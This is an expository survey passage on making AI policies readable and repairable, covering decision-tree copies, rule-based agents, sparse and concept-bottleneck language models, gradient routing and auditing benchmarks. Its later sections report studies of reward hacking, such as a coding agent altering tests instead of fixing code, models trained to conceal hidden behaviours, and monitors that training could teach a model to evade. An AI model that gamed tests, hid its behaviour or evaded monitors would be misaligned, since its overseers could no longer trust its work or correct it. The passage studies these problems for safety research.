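INTERPRETER gives the tree the difference between every pair of numbers, so a single branch can compare two positions by testing *player height − ball height*, which an ordinary tree can't do in one branch. On Atari, no tree without these differences came close to the networks' scores. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs, so the program first discards inputs that never change, such as the horizontal position of a *Pong* paddle. In *Seaquest*, this reduces 172 inputs to 54.

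INTERPRETER's other change is to turn the finished tree into Python "if" and "else" statements and merge redundant branches. The whole process takes a few minutes once the network is trained.

The resulting *Pong* program fits on half a page, scores 15.5 and contains six tests, one of which uses the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced that one variable:

```python
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
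    if Ball.y <= 0.25:    # was Enemy.y
        return "LEFT"
    else:
        return "RIGHT"
```

The edited program played ordinary *Pong* about as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped in the altered game LazyEnemy. The edit needed no retraining, unlike the SCoBots' repair.

Swapping one variable for the other worked so easily partly because the two are nearly interchangeable in ordinary play, so the old threshold of 0.25 still makes sense for the ball. Many shortcuts have no such substitute. A program copied from the CoinRun agent might contain only rules for running right and jumping over obstacles. It would have no variable to swap, so someone would have to write new code for finding the coin.

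The example also shows that people can read a rule without understanding it. In this game, "LEFT" moves the paddle down, so the original program moved down when the opponent was high up, the opposite of following the opponent. The rule seems to apply when the ball is on the far side, so the program may be preparing for a bounce off a wall, but nothing in the code confirms this. Kohler and colleagues could make the edit because they already knew from the SCoBots that the opponent's position was a misleading cue.

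In *Seaquest*, the problem was a wrong reward. The manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game mainly rewards shooting enemies, so the agent rarely brought the divers it had picked up to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added this at the top of a 32-node program:

```python
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The condition is meant to detect when the submarine is carrying a diver. After the edit, the share of games in which the agent rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. But while the condition holds, the submarine ignores every other rule in the program, including those for dealing with sharks, and the rescue figure doesn't measure any harm this causes.

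The *Seaquest* edit is an override. A developer could put the same two lines in front of the original network, and they would work even if nobody could read the rest of the policy. The same is true of the test that Bastani and colleagues added to their toy *Pong* tree, although reading the tree helped them find where the test was needed. Only the *Pong* edit by Kohler and colleagues changes a step inside the policy, so it is the best example of a repair that requires a readable program.

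### Where the programs fell short

With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the networks in six of eight Atari games. In *Tennis*, no program of up to 64 nodes matched the network. The game resembles *Pong*, but players also move towards and away from the net and change ends. Kohler and colleagues therefore made two programs of 32 nodes, one for each end of the court, and added a line that chooses between them. The combination did better than a single program with 64 nodes. Using a person's knowledge was sensible here, because the automatic method had not found this simple division by itself.

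The programs also failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, two simulated robots that have to balance while they move, so there is no adequate program to edit for agents like these.

Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate *Pong* policies from four methods. INTERPRETER's program received the highest ratings for how well people could explain, follow, trust and adjust it. But the participants did not edit any of the policies, and were told they didn't have to read them carefully. One of the alternatives was a set of polynomials with dozens of coefficients, and almost any short program would look good in comparison. The study is therefore weak evidence that people can repair these programs, and it provides no evidence about people without technical training.

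### Repairing the copy or the original

VIPER and INTERPRETER are both applied after training, and the policies they produce can replace the network. A developer can therefore use whatever architecture trains best and still end up with a policy that people can edit. This means the developer doesn't have to choose between explaining an opaque agent and building a readable one, at least where a small program can perform the task.

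How to judge the copy depends on its purpose. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that researchers often confuse two goals. If people study the copy to understand a network that stays in use, the copy should have high fidelity, meaning it picks the same actions as the network, including the wrong ones. If the copy replaces the network, only the copy's own performance matters.

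The two goals conflict wherever the network makes mistakes. Suppose the cart's network hits 95 barriers in 10,000 crossings, and engineers make three trees from it:

| Tree | Agrees with the network | Barriers hit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every decision | 100% | 95 |
| Stops at those 95 barriers, otherwise the same | 99.05% | 0 |
| Hits 95 additional barriers, otherwise the same | 99.05% | 190 |

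The tree that copies every decision explains the network best because it reproduces the network's fault. The tree that hits no barriers is the best replacement for the network, but someone who studied it would wrongly conclude that the network was safe. It also has the same fidelity score as the worst tree.

Bewley describes a similar result in earlier work on simulated driving. The largest trees agreed with the original drivers more than 99.9% of the time on new data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Fidelity is also harder to measure for agents, because a copy and its original gradually reach different states. A copy may match the network closely in the states the network visits but poorly in those the copy visits.

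Bewley criticises the VIPER paper for using a tree to prove properties of the network it came from. This seems unfair, because Bastani and colleagues present the tree as the policy to be used and acknowledge that their proofs don't cover the network. But the criticism does apply to anyone who edits a copy and keeps running the original, since changing `Enemy.y` to `Ball.y` in a Python file has no effect on the network. Engineers could train the network to imitate the edited program, but further training carries the usual risk of damaging other behaviour.

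A copy can lose a shortcut even if nobody edits it. Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree to copy a network that played Atari *Pong*. The network saw the whole screen and may well have used the opponent as a cue, but the tree received information only about the ball and its own paddle. The tree still achieved the perfect score of 21. If the network did follow the opponent, its moves in ordinary play would also have fitted the ball's position, and the tree could learn only the rule based on the ball.

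This suggests an easy way to repair shortcuts: copy the network into a tree whose inputs leave out the misleading cue. The researchers weren't trying to remove a shortcut and did not test the tree on altered games, so the idea needs a proper experiment. It could only work if the remaining inputs include the right cue. Engineers would also have to leave situations in which the two cues disagree out of the tree's training data, because the network's answers there would teach the tree the wrong action.

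### Building a policy from rules

Some researchers write the policy as rules from the start, so there is no network to copy. In *Kintsugi*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write and repair the rules. The model works only between rounds of play, and a simple program applies the finished rules.

The rules belong to a larger knowledge base, which also records facts about objects, the effects of actions and the steps of each task. In one example, an agent in a text-based household game carried an object to a closed cabinet and repeatedly tried to put it inside. The repair added a rule that amounts to this:

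```
if the agent holds the target object
   and is at the destination
   and the destination is closed but can be opened:
       open it
```

A proposed edit must pass several checks before it becomes part of the policy. A program first checks its form, for example that the rule refers only to conditions and actions that exist. The agent then plays the tasks that the edit should fix, along with a protected set of other tasks. The edit must raise the success rate on the target tasks, or leave it unchanged while improving another measure, such as the number of invalid actions. It must not lower the success rate on the protected tasks. If it fails either condition, the old rules stay in place.

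Cao and colleagues started with an empty set of rules, which solved none of the 134 household tasks. Three rounds of editing added 13 rules:

| Rules added | Type of task | Solved before | Solved after | Change in earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Moving objects | 0 of 41 | 41 of 41 | None |
| 2 | Examining an object under a lamp | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 | None |
| 3 | Cleaning, heating or cooling an object | 0 of 75 | 75 of 75 | None |

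As far as the tests could measure, these edits changed only the behavior they were meant to change. The checks also rejected some plausible rules. A rule to open every container would have helped with closed cabinets, but it could also have wasted steps or produced invalid actions. A rule that applied whenever the agent held an object could have interfered with the lamp tasks. The policy uses the first rule whose conditions hold, so a broad rule near the top can block more specific rules below it.

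But the experiment mostly filled gaps in an unfinished policy. The agent could not heat food because it had no rule for doing so, and adding one did not require removing faulty behavior. This is much easier than correcting a shortcut that affects behavior throughout a trained policy. People had also supplied the basic conditions and actions from which the language model built its rules. Without a ready-made list of high-level task steps, a weaker model, GPT-4o, kept proposing faulty rules and never reached a working policy.

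The perfect score should also be read with some caution. In a run that Cao and colleagues document in detail, every check used the same 134 tasks that produced the final score. They describe the score as completing a fixed set of tests and do not claim that the agent can handle household tasks in general.

The checks don't require a readable policy. A developer could retrain a network and reject any version that breaks a protected task, as Shao and colleagues reran whole groups of tasks to judge their patches for language agents. The advantage of rules is probably that more candidate repairs pass, because adding a rule for lamps doesn't change the rules for cabinets, while retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere. Cao and colleagues did not put both kinds of repair through the same checks to test this.

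Rules helped less when the robot could not reliably carry out the steps they specified. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent succeeded in 68 of 75 attempts, but it failed all five attempts at hanging up a tool. The rules could specify the right steps, but the robot had no reliable movement for inserting a frame into a narrow gap. On a separate door-opening task, the agent still succeeded in at most two of 20 attempts after 38 attempted edits, because its motor controls were too limited. The rules also read object positions directly from the simulator, so these experiments avoid the errors a camera would introduce.

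### When a readable policy is too large to read

Decision trees can still grow too large for anyone to understand as a whole. When each test has two outcomes, just under half of a tree's nodes are tests, so VIPER's 31-node tree for toy *Pong* contains 15 tests and its 769-node tree for Atari *Pong* contains 384. Its tree for HalfCheetah, a running robot, has 9,757 nodes, including 4,878 tests, and still earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

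The total number of tests matters less for checking a single decision. If the 769-node tree were balanced, each decision would involve only about nine tests. Kohler and colleagues therefore distinguish the effort of tracing one action from that of reading the whole policy. They estimate the first by how long a computer takes to choose an action and the second by the size of the program. Repair involves both kinds of effort, because someone can find the cause of one crash by tracing one path but has to check the other paths to see whether the same fault occurs elsewhere.

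Short programs can be confusing too. The 32-node *Seaquest* program contains a test that subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. INTERPRETER's trees can test the difference between any two inputs, and some of the differences they use mean nothing to a person. An editor could not predict the effect of changing the threshold in such a test.

A computer can help with a large tree by answering questions about it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer such questions for different kinds of models. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. For the cart, their questions might look like this:

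| Question | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Is a lit lamp enough to make the cart stop, whatever else it sees? | Quick | Hard |
| How few inputs would have to change for the cart to act differently here? | Quick | Hard |
| In how many situations with the lamp off does the cart stop? | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees this decision? | Hard | Harder still |

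"Quick" means that the time needed grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, the time needed by any method grows very rapidly in the worst case.

The question about the lit lamp is almost exactly the one engineers need to ask about a suspected shortcut. To answer it for a tree, a program fixes the lamp at "lit", follows both branches wherever a test involves another input, and checks whether every leaf it reaches is "stop". It needs to visit each node at most once. For a network with 30 inputs, fixing the lamp leaves 2²⁹, or about 537 million, combinations of the others. Clever methods can often avoid checking every combination, but they aren't guaranteed to do so for every network.

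Bastani and colleagues saw a similar difference in practice. They measured how far the inputs to a *Pong* policy could shift before its action changed. The calculation took less than three seconds for the tree in each of five situations. For a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and had not finished after an hour in the fifth. The tree and network calculations used different software, which Kohler and colleagues consider a problem for comparisons of this kind.

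The theory does not prove trees are always easier to understand. Barceló and colleagues say their measure is only a stand-in for human understanding, and the last row of their results shows that even a tree can be hard to explain briefly. The time also depends on the size of the model, and a tree can be far larger than a network that does the same thing. For example, if the cart has to stop when an odd number of 20 lamps are lit, a tree has to test all 20 lamps on every path, which requires more than a million leaves, but a small network can add them up.

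*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, therefore start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and cut them down. Their most successful method counts how often the policy uses each node and removes the least-used ones. It then runs the policy again and accepts the cut only if the reward hasn't fallen too far. Otherwise, it tries removing fewer nodes at once.

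In a spacecraft-landing task, removing branches reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average reward fell from 237 to 206. The reward varied widely between landings, so the exact loss is uncertain. On some tasks, removing branches slightly improved the policy, perhaps because those branches had fitted noise in the data.

Pruning can't improve a tree that copies the network poorly. Even with 1,024 leaves allowed, Ringer and Tokic's tree for HalfCheetah scored 5,023 points to the network's 8,898, and their tree for Walker2d scored 1,815 to the network's 3,917. The HalfCheetah result conflicts with Kohler and colleagues' report of matching the network with far smaller programs, and neither paper explains the difference.

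Removing rarely used branches is also risky for a repaired policy, because repairs often concern rare situations. Suppose the cart's tree has a branch that makes it stop at closed barriers when the lamp has failed, which happens at 100 of 10,000 crossings. Cutting this branch would cause 100 crashes. The cart would lose 1,000 points in penalties and another 100 for crossings it didn't clear, so its score would fall from 10,000 to 8,900. If the engineers accept any cut that lowers the reward by less than 15%, the pruning program will remove the branch and bring back the shortcut. They could prevent this by testing the pruned tree separately on failed lamps, as Cao and colleagues do with their protected tasks.

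## Language models trained to have readable internals

Kohler and colleagues could repair a *Pong* agent by changing one variable because its whole policy fitted on half a page. Many newer agents run on language models with billions of weights, far too many to turn into a program that anyone could read. Researchers have tried to train language models whose internals are partly readable, or at least divided into parts with known functions.

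Many language models write out readable reasoning before they answer, but correcting a faulty step only helps if the answer depends on the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake. These edits often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely did on others. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. Among the cases where a hint affected the answer, the share in which the written reasoning mentioned it was often below 20%. Guide Labs, a company that builds readable models, argues in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this happens because ordinary training doesn't tie the written reasoning to the computation behind the answer. Newer models may behave differently, so anyone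 repairing a model this way has to test whether its answers follow the edited text.

### Networks with most weights at zero

Networks are hard to read partly because they have so many connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers, the standard type of network for language, that were built at OpenAI with very few connections. After each training step, a program keeps the largest connection weights in each layer's tables and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls gradually, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

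The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest group of units that could still do the task while every other unit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

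The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A component that copies information from earlier text uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

Another circuit chooses between one and two closing brackets at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. In a simplified version with a threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

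| List | Opening brackets | Length in tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket | One bracket |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets | Two brackets |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket | Two brackets |

Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would mislead the model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also correctly predicted that stray opening brackets in a comment before the list would cause the opposite error.

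The researchers diagnosed the error but did not repair it. The simplified circuit suggests that a small edit would not be enough. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would fix the long nested list, but the short simple list would then get two brackets. No threshold can work for all three lists, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so the model would need a different way of counting.

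The researchers did edit an ordinary model with the help of a sparse one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit made it more likely to put a colon after "return True", where Python needs a new line. These edits show control over the model by causing mistakes, as did the edits that blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws.

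A model can have readable circuits for a few tasks without being readable as a whole. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set weights to zero one at a time, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then checked each rule on new text. The rule held up for about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from a sparse model by Gao and colleagues, compared with 0.4% in a small ordinary model. In a fairer comparison between two models with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparsity helps, but someone repairing even the best of these models would lack a reliable description of most of its nonzero weights.

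Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Predictions built from named concepts

A language model can have a concept bottleneck too. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes such models for classifying and generating text. Guide Labs has since built a much larger one, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. The company says earlier language models with interpretable designs were substantially smaller.

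Steerling works in four steps:

1. Before training, software extracts topics from millions of documents and merges them into more than 33,000 named concepts. It then labels the training text with them, passage by passage.
2. The network reads a text and produces a vector *h* for each missing word, much as an ordinary language model does.
3. A concept module splits *h* into three parts. The first, *k*, combines the named concepts that are active. The second, *u*, combines unnamed concepts that the model forms during training, of which there are three times as many. The third, *ε*, is whatever remains.
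4. The output layer gives every possible word a score, which is the sum of what the three parts contribute:

score = *k* · *w* + *u* · *w* + *ε* · *w*

Here *w* is the output layer's vector for the word. Suppose "stock" scores 6, with 2 points from named concepts, 3.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. If a concept for investing contributes 1.5 of the 2 points from named concepts, removing that contribution lowers the score to 4.5.

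The sum is exact, but this alone is little evidence of readability. The remainder is defined as the difference between *h* and the other two parts, so the three parts would add up to *h* even if the concept names were meaningless. A pseudonymous forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises a related worry, that the model could look interpretable while the named concepts have no effect on its decisions. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for about 88% of the size of the scores, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the part that people can read may be much smaller.

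Edits are a better test of whether the named concepts matter. To make the model write about a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the activations in several layers. This resembles steering an ordinary network, except that the model has already learned to use this vector in its own predictions. The company tried 72 randomly chosen concepts and had another language model rate the resulting texts from 0 to 2, once for how strongly the concept appeared and once for the quality of the writing. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings:

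| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Early version, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Early version, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Later version, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly changes what the model writes, which answers part of the forum post's objection. But in the early version, giving each concept a name and a vector did not make all of them work as controls. Roughly a third never became active however strongly Guide Labs pushed them, a problem it associates with rarer concepts. It concluded that the model had not learned to respond to such edits because its training had never included them. The company therefore added short training phases that taught the model to respond to injected concepts.

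The prompt is a useful baseline for correcting a model without an explanation, because it requires no access to the model's internals. The early version with the prompt had a slightly higher combined score than the later version with steering. Prompting the later version as well would have made the comparison fairer.

Repairing a model often means removing a concept, which can have side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a publishing concept, words such as "ISBN" and "Publisher" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely. Its current method lowers only the scores of words that the concept makes more likely.

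The evidence that removing concepts works is mainly demonstrations. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* gives a few examples of edits that removed an unwanted concept, and Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates suppressing concepts as well as adding and combining them. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), makes the stronger claim that such control can replace thousands of safety training examples. Supporting that claim would require a direct comparison with safety training, including how often each method prevents the unwanted behaviour and how much useful behaviour it damages.

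Steerling also performs well behind many ordinary models of its size. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) but behind LLaMA3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Guide Labs points out that these competitors used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. It also found that in much smaller models, the concept module reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. That is encouraging, but measuring how much of Steerling's gap comes from its design would require comparing it with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module.

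Steerling's weakness at programming matters more for agents. It solved only 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short functions. Guide Labs lists correcting an agent's concepts mid-task as a future possibility. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, June 2026) announced a version trained to follow instructions, available by invitation as a research preview.

### Confining a capability to a removable part

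People may not need to read how a capability works if they know where it is and can delete it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, propose training a network so that chosen capabilities end up in chosen places. Ordinary training changes each weight *w* by a small multiple *η* of its gradient *g*, which indicates how the weight affects the error. In a simple form of gradient routing, the change also depends on a mask *m*:

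*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m* · *g*

Suppose developers want to be able to remove a model's knowledge of viruses. They reserve some units for this topic. When the model trains on text about viruses, the mask is 1 for the reserved units' weights and 0 for the others, so the text updates only those weights. After training, the developers delete the reserved units.

Labels don't have to cover every relevant text. Once the reserved units have learned about viruses, they also help the model predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces the remaining error, so other units are less likely to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It gives gradient routing an advantage over leaving labelled text out of training, because a model trained without the labelled text still learns from any relevant text that was left unlabelled.

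Deletion can still do a lot of damage. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small part of a model with 700 million parameters. They deleted this part, briefly retrained the model on general text and then trained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. The table gives the increase in prediction error compared with the model before deletion:

| Text | Right after deletion | After both rounds of retraining |
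|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| General | +1.94 | +0.03 |

At first, deletion hurt performance on general text even more than on virology. Retraining repaired nearly all of the general damage but also most of the intended damage to virology performance, so the lasting effect was selective but fairly small.

Later versions did better. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Their method made the model learn other knowledge about 6% more slowly. Restoring its original performance on biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge after training.

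*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so developers could switch each subject on or off. One training run had roughly the same effect as training five separate models on different selections of text, and used a fifth of the computation.

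Roland and colleagues measured how much of a removed subject remained in a model by finding what share of an ordinary model's training would give the same performance on that subject. When only half the training text had labels, the figure was 60% for gradient routing and 85% for leaving out the labelled text. Some of this performance would remain even if the subject were completely removed, because general knowledge of language helps a model predict specialised text. With complete labels, a simpler method that trains a small add-on for each subject worked about as well as gradient routing. The researchers have not tested whether the separation survives later training, such as the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into an agent.

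These experiments remove knowledge, but most errors in trained agents concern behaviour. Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing on a small reinforcement learning agent that was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a 5 × 5 grid. The supervisor could tell which square the agent had reached in only some games, and the agent could see which games these were. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the ghost in those games and to go to the ghost in the others if it was nearby.

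To prevent this, the researchers gave the agent two modules. Whenever the supervisor knew which square the agent had reached, only the module for that square learned from the game. After training, they kept only the diamond module. With 5% of squares supervised, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. The method corrected a wrong-reward error, although in a very simple world where good and bad behaviour separate neatly. Cloud and colleagues caution that an agent will not always behave coherently after part of it is deleted.

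*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to language models during reinforcement learning, to remove wrong-reward errors such as a coding agent altering a test instead of fixing the program. Its method, GRAFT, uses a monitor to flag such behaviour, and training on the flagged cases changes only a small add-on to the network. Developers delete the add-on after training. The paper reports that this removes the unwanted behaviour and preserves performance on the intended tasks.

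GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, so training does not reward the model for evading the monitor. Penalising whatever the monitor flags would be a more obvious remedy, but it might teach the model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. GRAFT still needs a monitor that recognises at least some of the bad behaviour during training, so developers must know what to look for before they can remove it. If a new error turns up in a finished model, they cannot remove it by deleting an add-on.

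### Whether readable models have to match leading ones

None of the readable models comes close to the leading language models in ability, and Gao and colleagues accept that sparse models are unlikely ever to do so. A developer who used a readable model for a demanding agent would therefore give up a great deal of ability for internals that are only partly readable.

One reply is that readable models can serve as test beds. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and studying their circuits to learn what to look for in stronger models. The bracket error supports this idea, since the researchers found it by reading a sparse model and then saw it in ordinary ones. But this is a single example from a simple task, and stronger models may solve harder tasks in ways that no small model uses.

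Another approach is to attach readable or removable parts to an ordinary model. Guide Labs estimates that its concept module, which makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters, would make up less than 1% of a leading model's. GRAFT's add-on leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Of all these designs, gradient routing has the best evidence of removing unwanted behaviour from an agent, and it does this without anyone working out how the network produces the behaviour.

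Gao and colleagues also propose using bridges to connect a leading model to a sparse one that covers only a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception. This would take much less compute than making the whole model sparse. But researchers would be using the sparse model to explain a different network, so they would need to check its fidelity to that network, as they would with a decision tree copied from a policy that stays in use.

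## Measuring whether an explanation leads to a repair

A readable copy that closely matches the original model is a faithful explanation, but it may not help anyone repair the model. Most studies so far either tested an explanation without attempting a repair, or repaired an agent without checking how much the explanation helped. RICE, with its random explanations, is one of the exceptions. Some researchers have now designed tests that separate these steps.

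### Why the usual scores are not enough

Rachum and colleagues sort existing evaluations by whether they measure how satisfied people are with an explanation, how closely it matches the agent, or how well it lets people predict what the agent will do. An explanation can do well on all three and still hide the fault.

The decision tree that stopped the factory cart at every closed barrier, for example, agreed with the cart's network at 99.05% of crossings. Engineers would probably find it reassuring and could use it to predict nearly all of the cart's actions, but it was wrong about exactly the crossings where the cart's behavior needs repair.

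Even a completely faithful explanation may be useless for repair. The cart may indeed slow down on wet floors, but an engineer who investigates this will learn nothing about barriers. Only a comparison with repairs attempted without an explanation can show whether having one helps.

### A benchmark scored by the repaired agent

In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark built on such a comparison. A language model that can write and run code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method. The model can read the source code, run experiments, use the explanation method as often as its budget allows and retrain the agent. It then submits a repaired agent, which a separate program tests. The model has no access to the internet or the scoring program, so it can't look up a solution or change its score.

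The planned faults are small changes to the agent's training or environment. In one, an agent that collects treasure on a 6 × 6 grid is trained with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 points that is four steps away then counts for only 10 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.08, while a treasure worth 1 point that is one step away counts for 0.3, so the agent learns to collect small treasures nearby. In other faults, a data centre's temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, or a traffic-light controller trained on quiet roads is used at rush hour.

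The repair score compares the agent's performance after the repair with that of the broken agent and of one that never had the fault:

score = (after − broken) / (clean − broken)

Suppose the broken agent earns 20 points and the clean one earns 100. A coding model with an importance map repairs the agent to 76 points, for a score of (76 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.7. Without the map, the same model repairs it to 60 points, for a score of 0.5, so the map adds 0.2. The benchmark limits scores to between 0 and 1, so a repair that lowered the agent to 12 points would score 0, the same as doing nothing. To show such harm, the researchers also plan to report the score without these limits, which here is −0.1.

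The attempt without an explanation is one of two controls. In the other, the coding model receives a plain description of the fault. If it then scored 0.9, the description would have raised its score by 0.4, twice as much as the map did. The remaining 0.1 needed for a perfect score would be due to the difficulty of building the fix.

Rachum and colleagues also expect at least one explanation method to worsen the repair of at least one fault. A method might point to something that is true of the agent but did not cause the failure, and the coding model would waste effort on it. Some of the many combinations of method and fault will look harmful by chance, so the researchers plan to repeat each combination at least six times and correct for the number of comparisons.

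One weakness of the design is that the coding model can read the training code. A good programmer might notice a discount factor of 0.3 there without any explanation, which would leave the explanation methods little room to help. The researchers also acknowledge that a result may depend on how well someone has packaged a method's instructions and examples, and that a method that helps a language model may not help a person.

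The researchers published the design of EvalXRL before they had any results. They described a pilot as the immediate next step, but no pilot results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Evidence from hidden behaviour in language models

The closest completed experiments test whether explanation tools help an investigator discover what is wrong with a language model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An investigating agent, run by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. The agent then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

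With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Three prompting techniques, such as having the model continue raw text instead of answering a question, made no difference when the agent had to write the prompts itself. When another language model wrote many varied prompts for it, the same techniques raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. This supports the concern about packaging, because the techniques had not changed.

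Tools that read or alter a model's activations did less well. On one of the four groups of models, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more thoroughly to hide their behaviour. One tool, which steered the models towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Rachum and colleagues predict this kind of harm.

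Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap". A tool may produce good evidence, but the agent may not use the tool, may get distracted by noise or may fail to draw the right conclusion. In one model that hardcoded test answers to impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool was quite helpful with a model biased against AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of such clues.

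In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled more tightly for what an investigator can learn just by asking the model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden decision tree that used one to four of ten named facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

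An investigating model saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool for the same ten cases. It wrote down the rule it thought the model was using, and another model applied this rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the share of decisions it predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
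| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's answers were truthful, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only relevance patching and a simpler related method reliably helped. Both estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision. The other tools for examining the model's internals were no better than the ten examples alone. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools' output mostly reflected which facts were present, not which ones the model used.

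Relevance patching may be more useful for repair than these figures indicate. An engineer who wants to remove the lamp from the cart's input needs to know that the lamp matters, but not how bright it must be for the cart to react. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the investigator named the relevant facts, penalising both missing facts and wrongly included ones. For the most complicated rules, relevance patching raised this score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but prediction accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

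Both studies test only diagnosis. Nobody went on to remove the hidden behaviour or change the hidden rule, so the results don't show whether a better diagnosis would have led to a better repair.

### From a correct diagnosis to a fix

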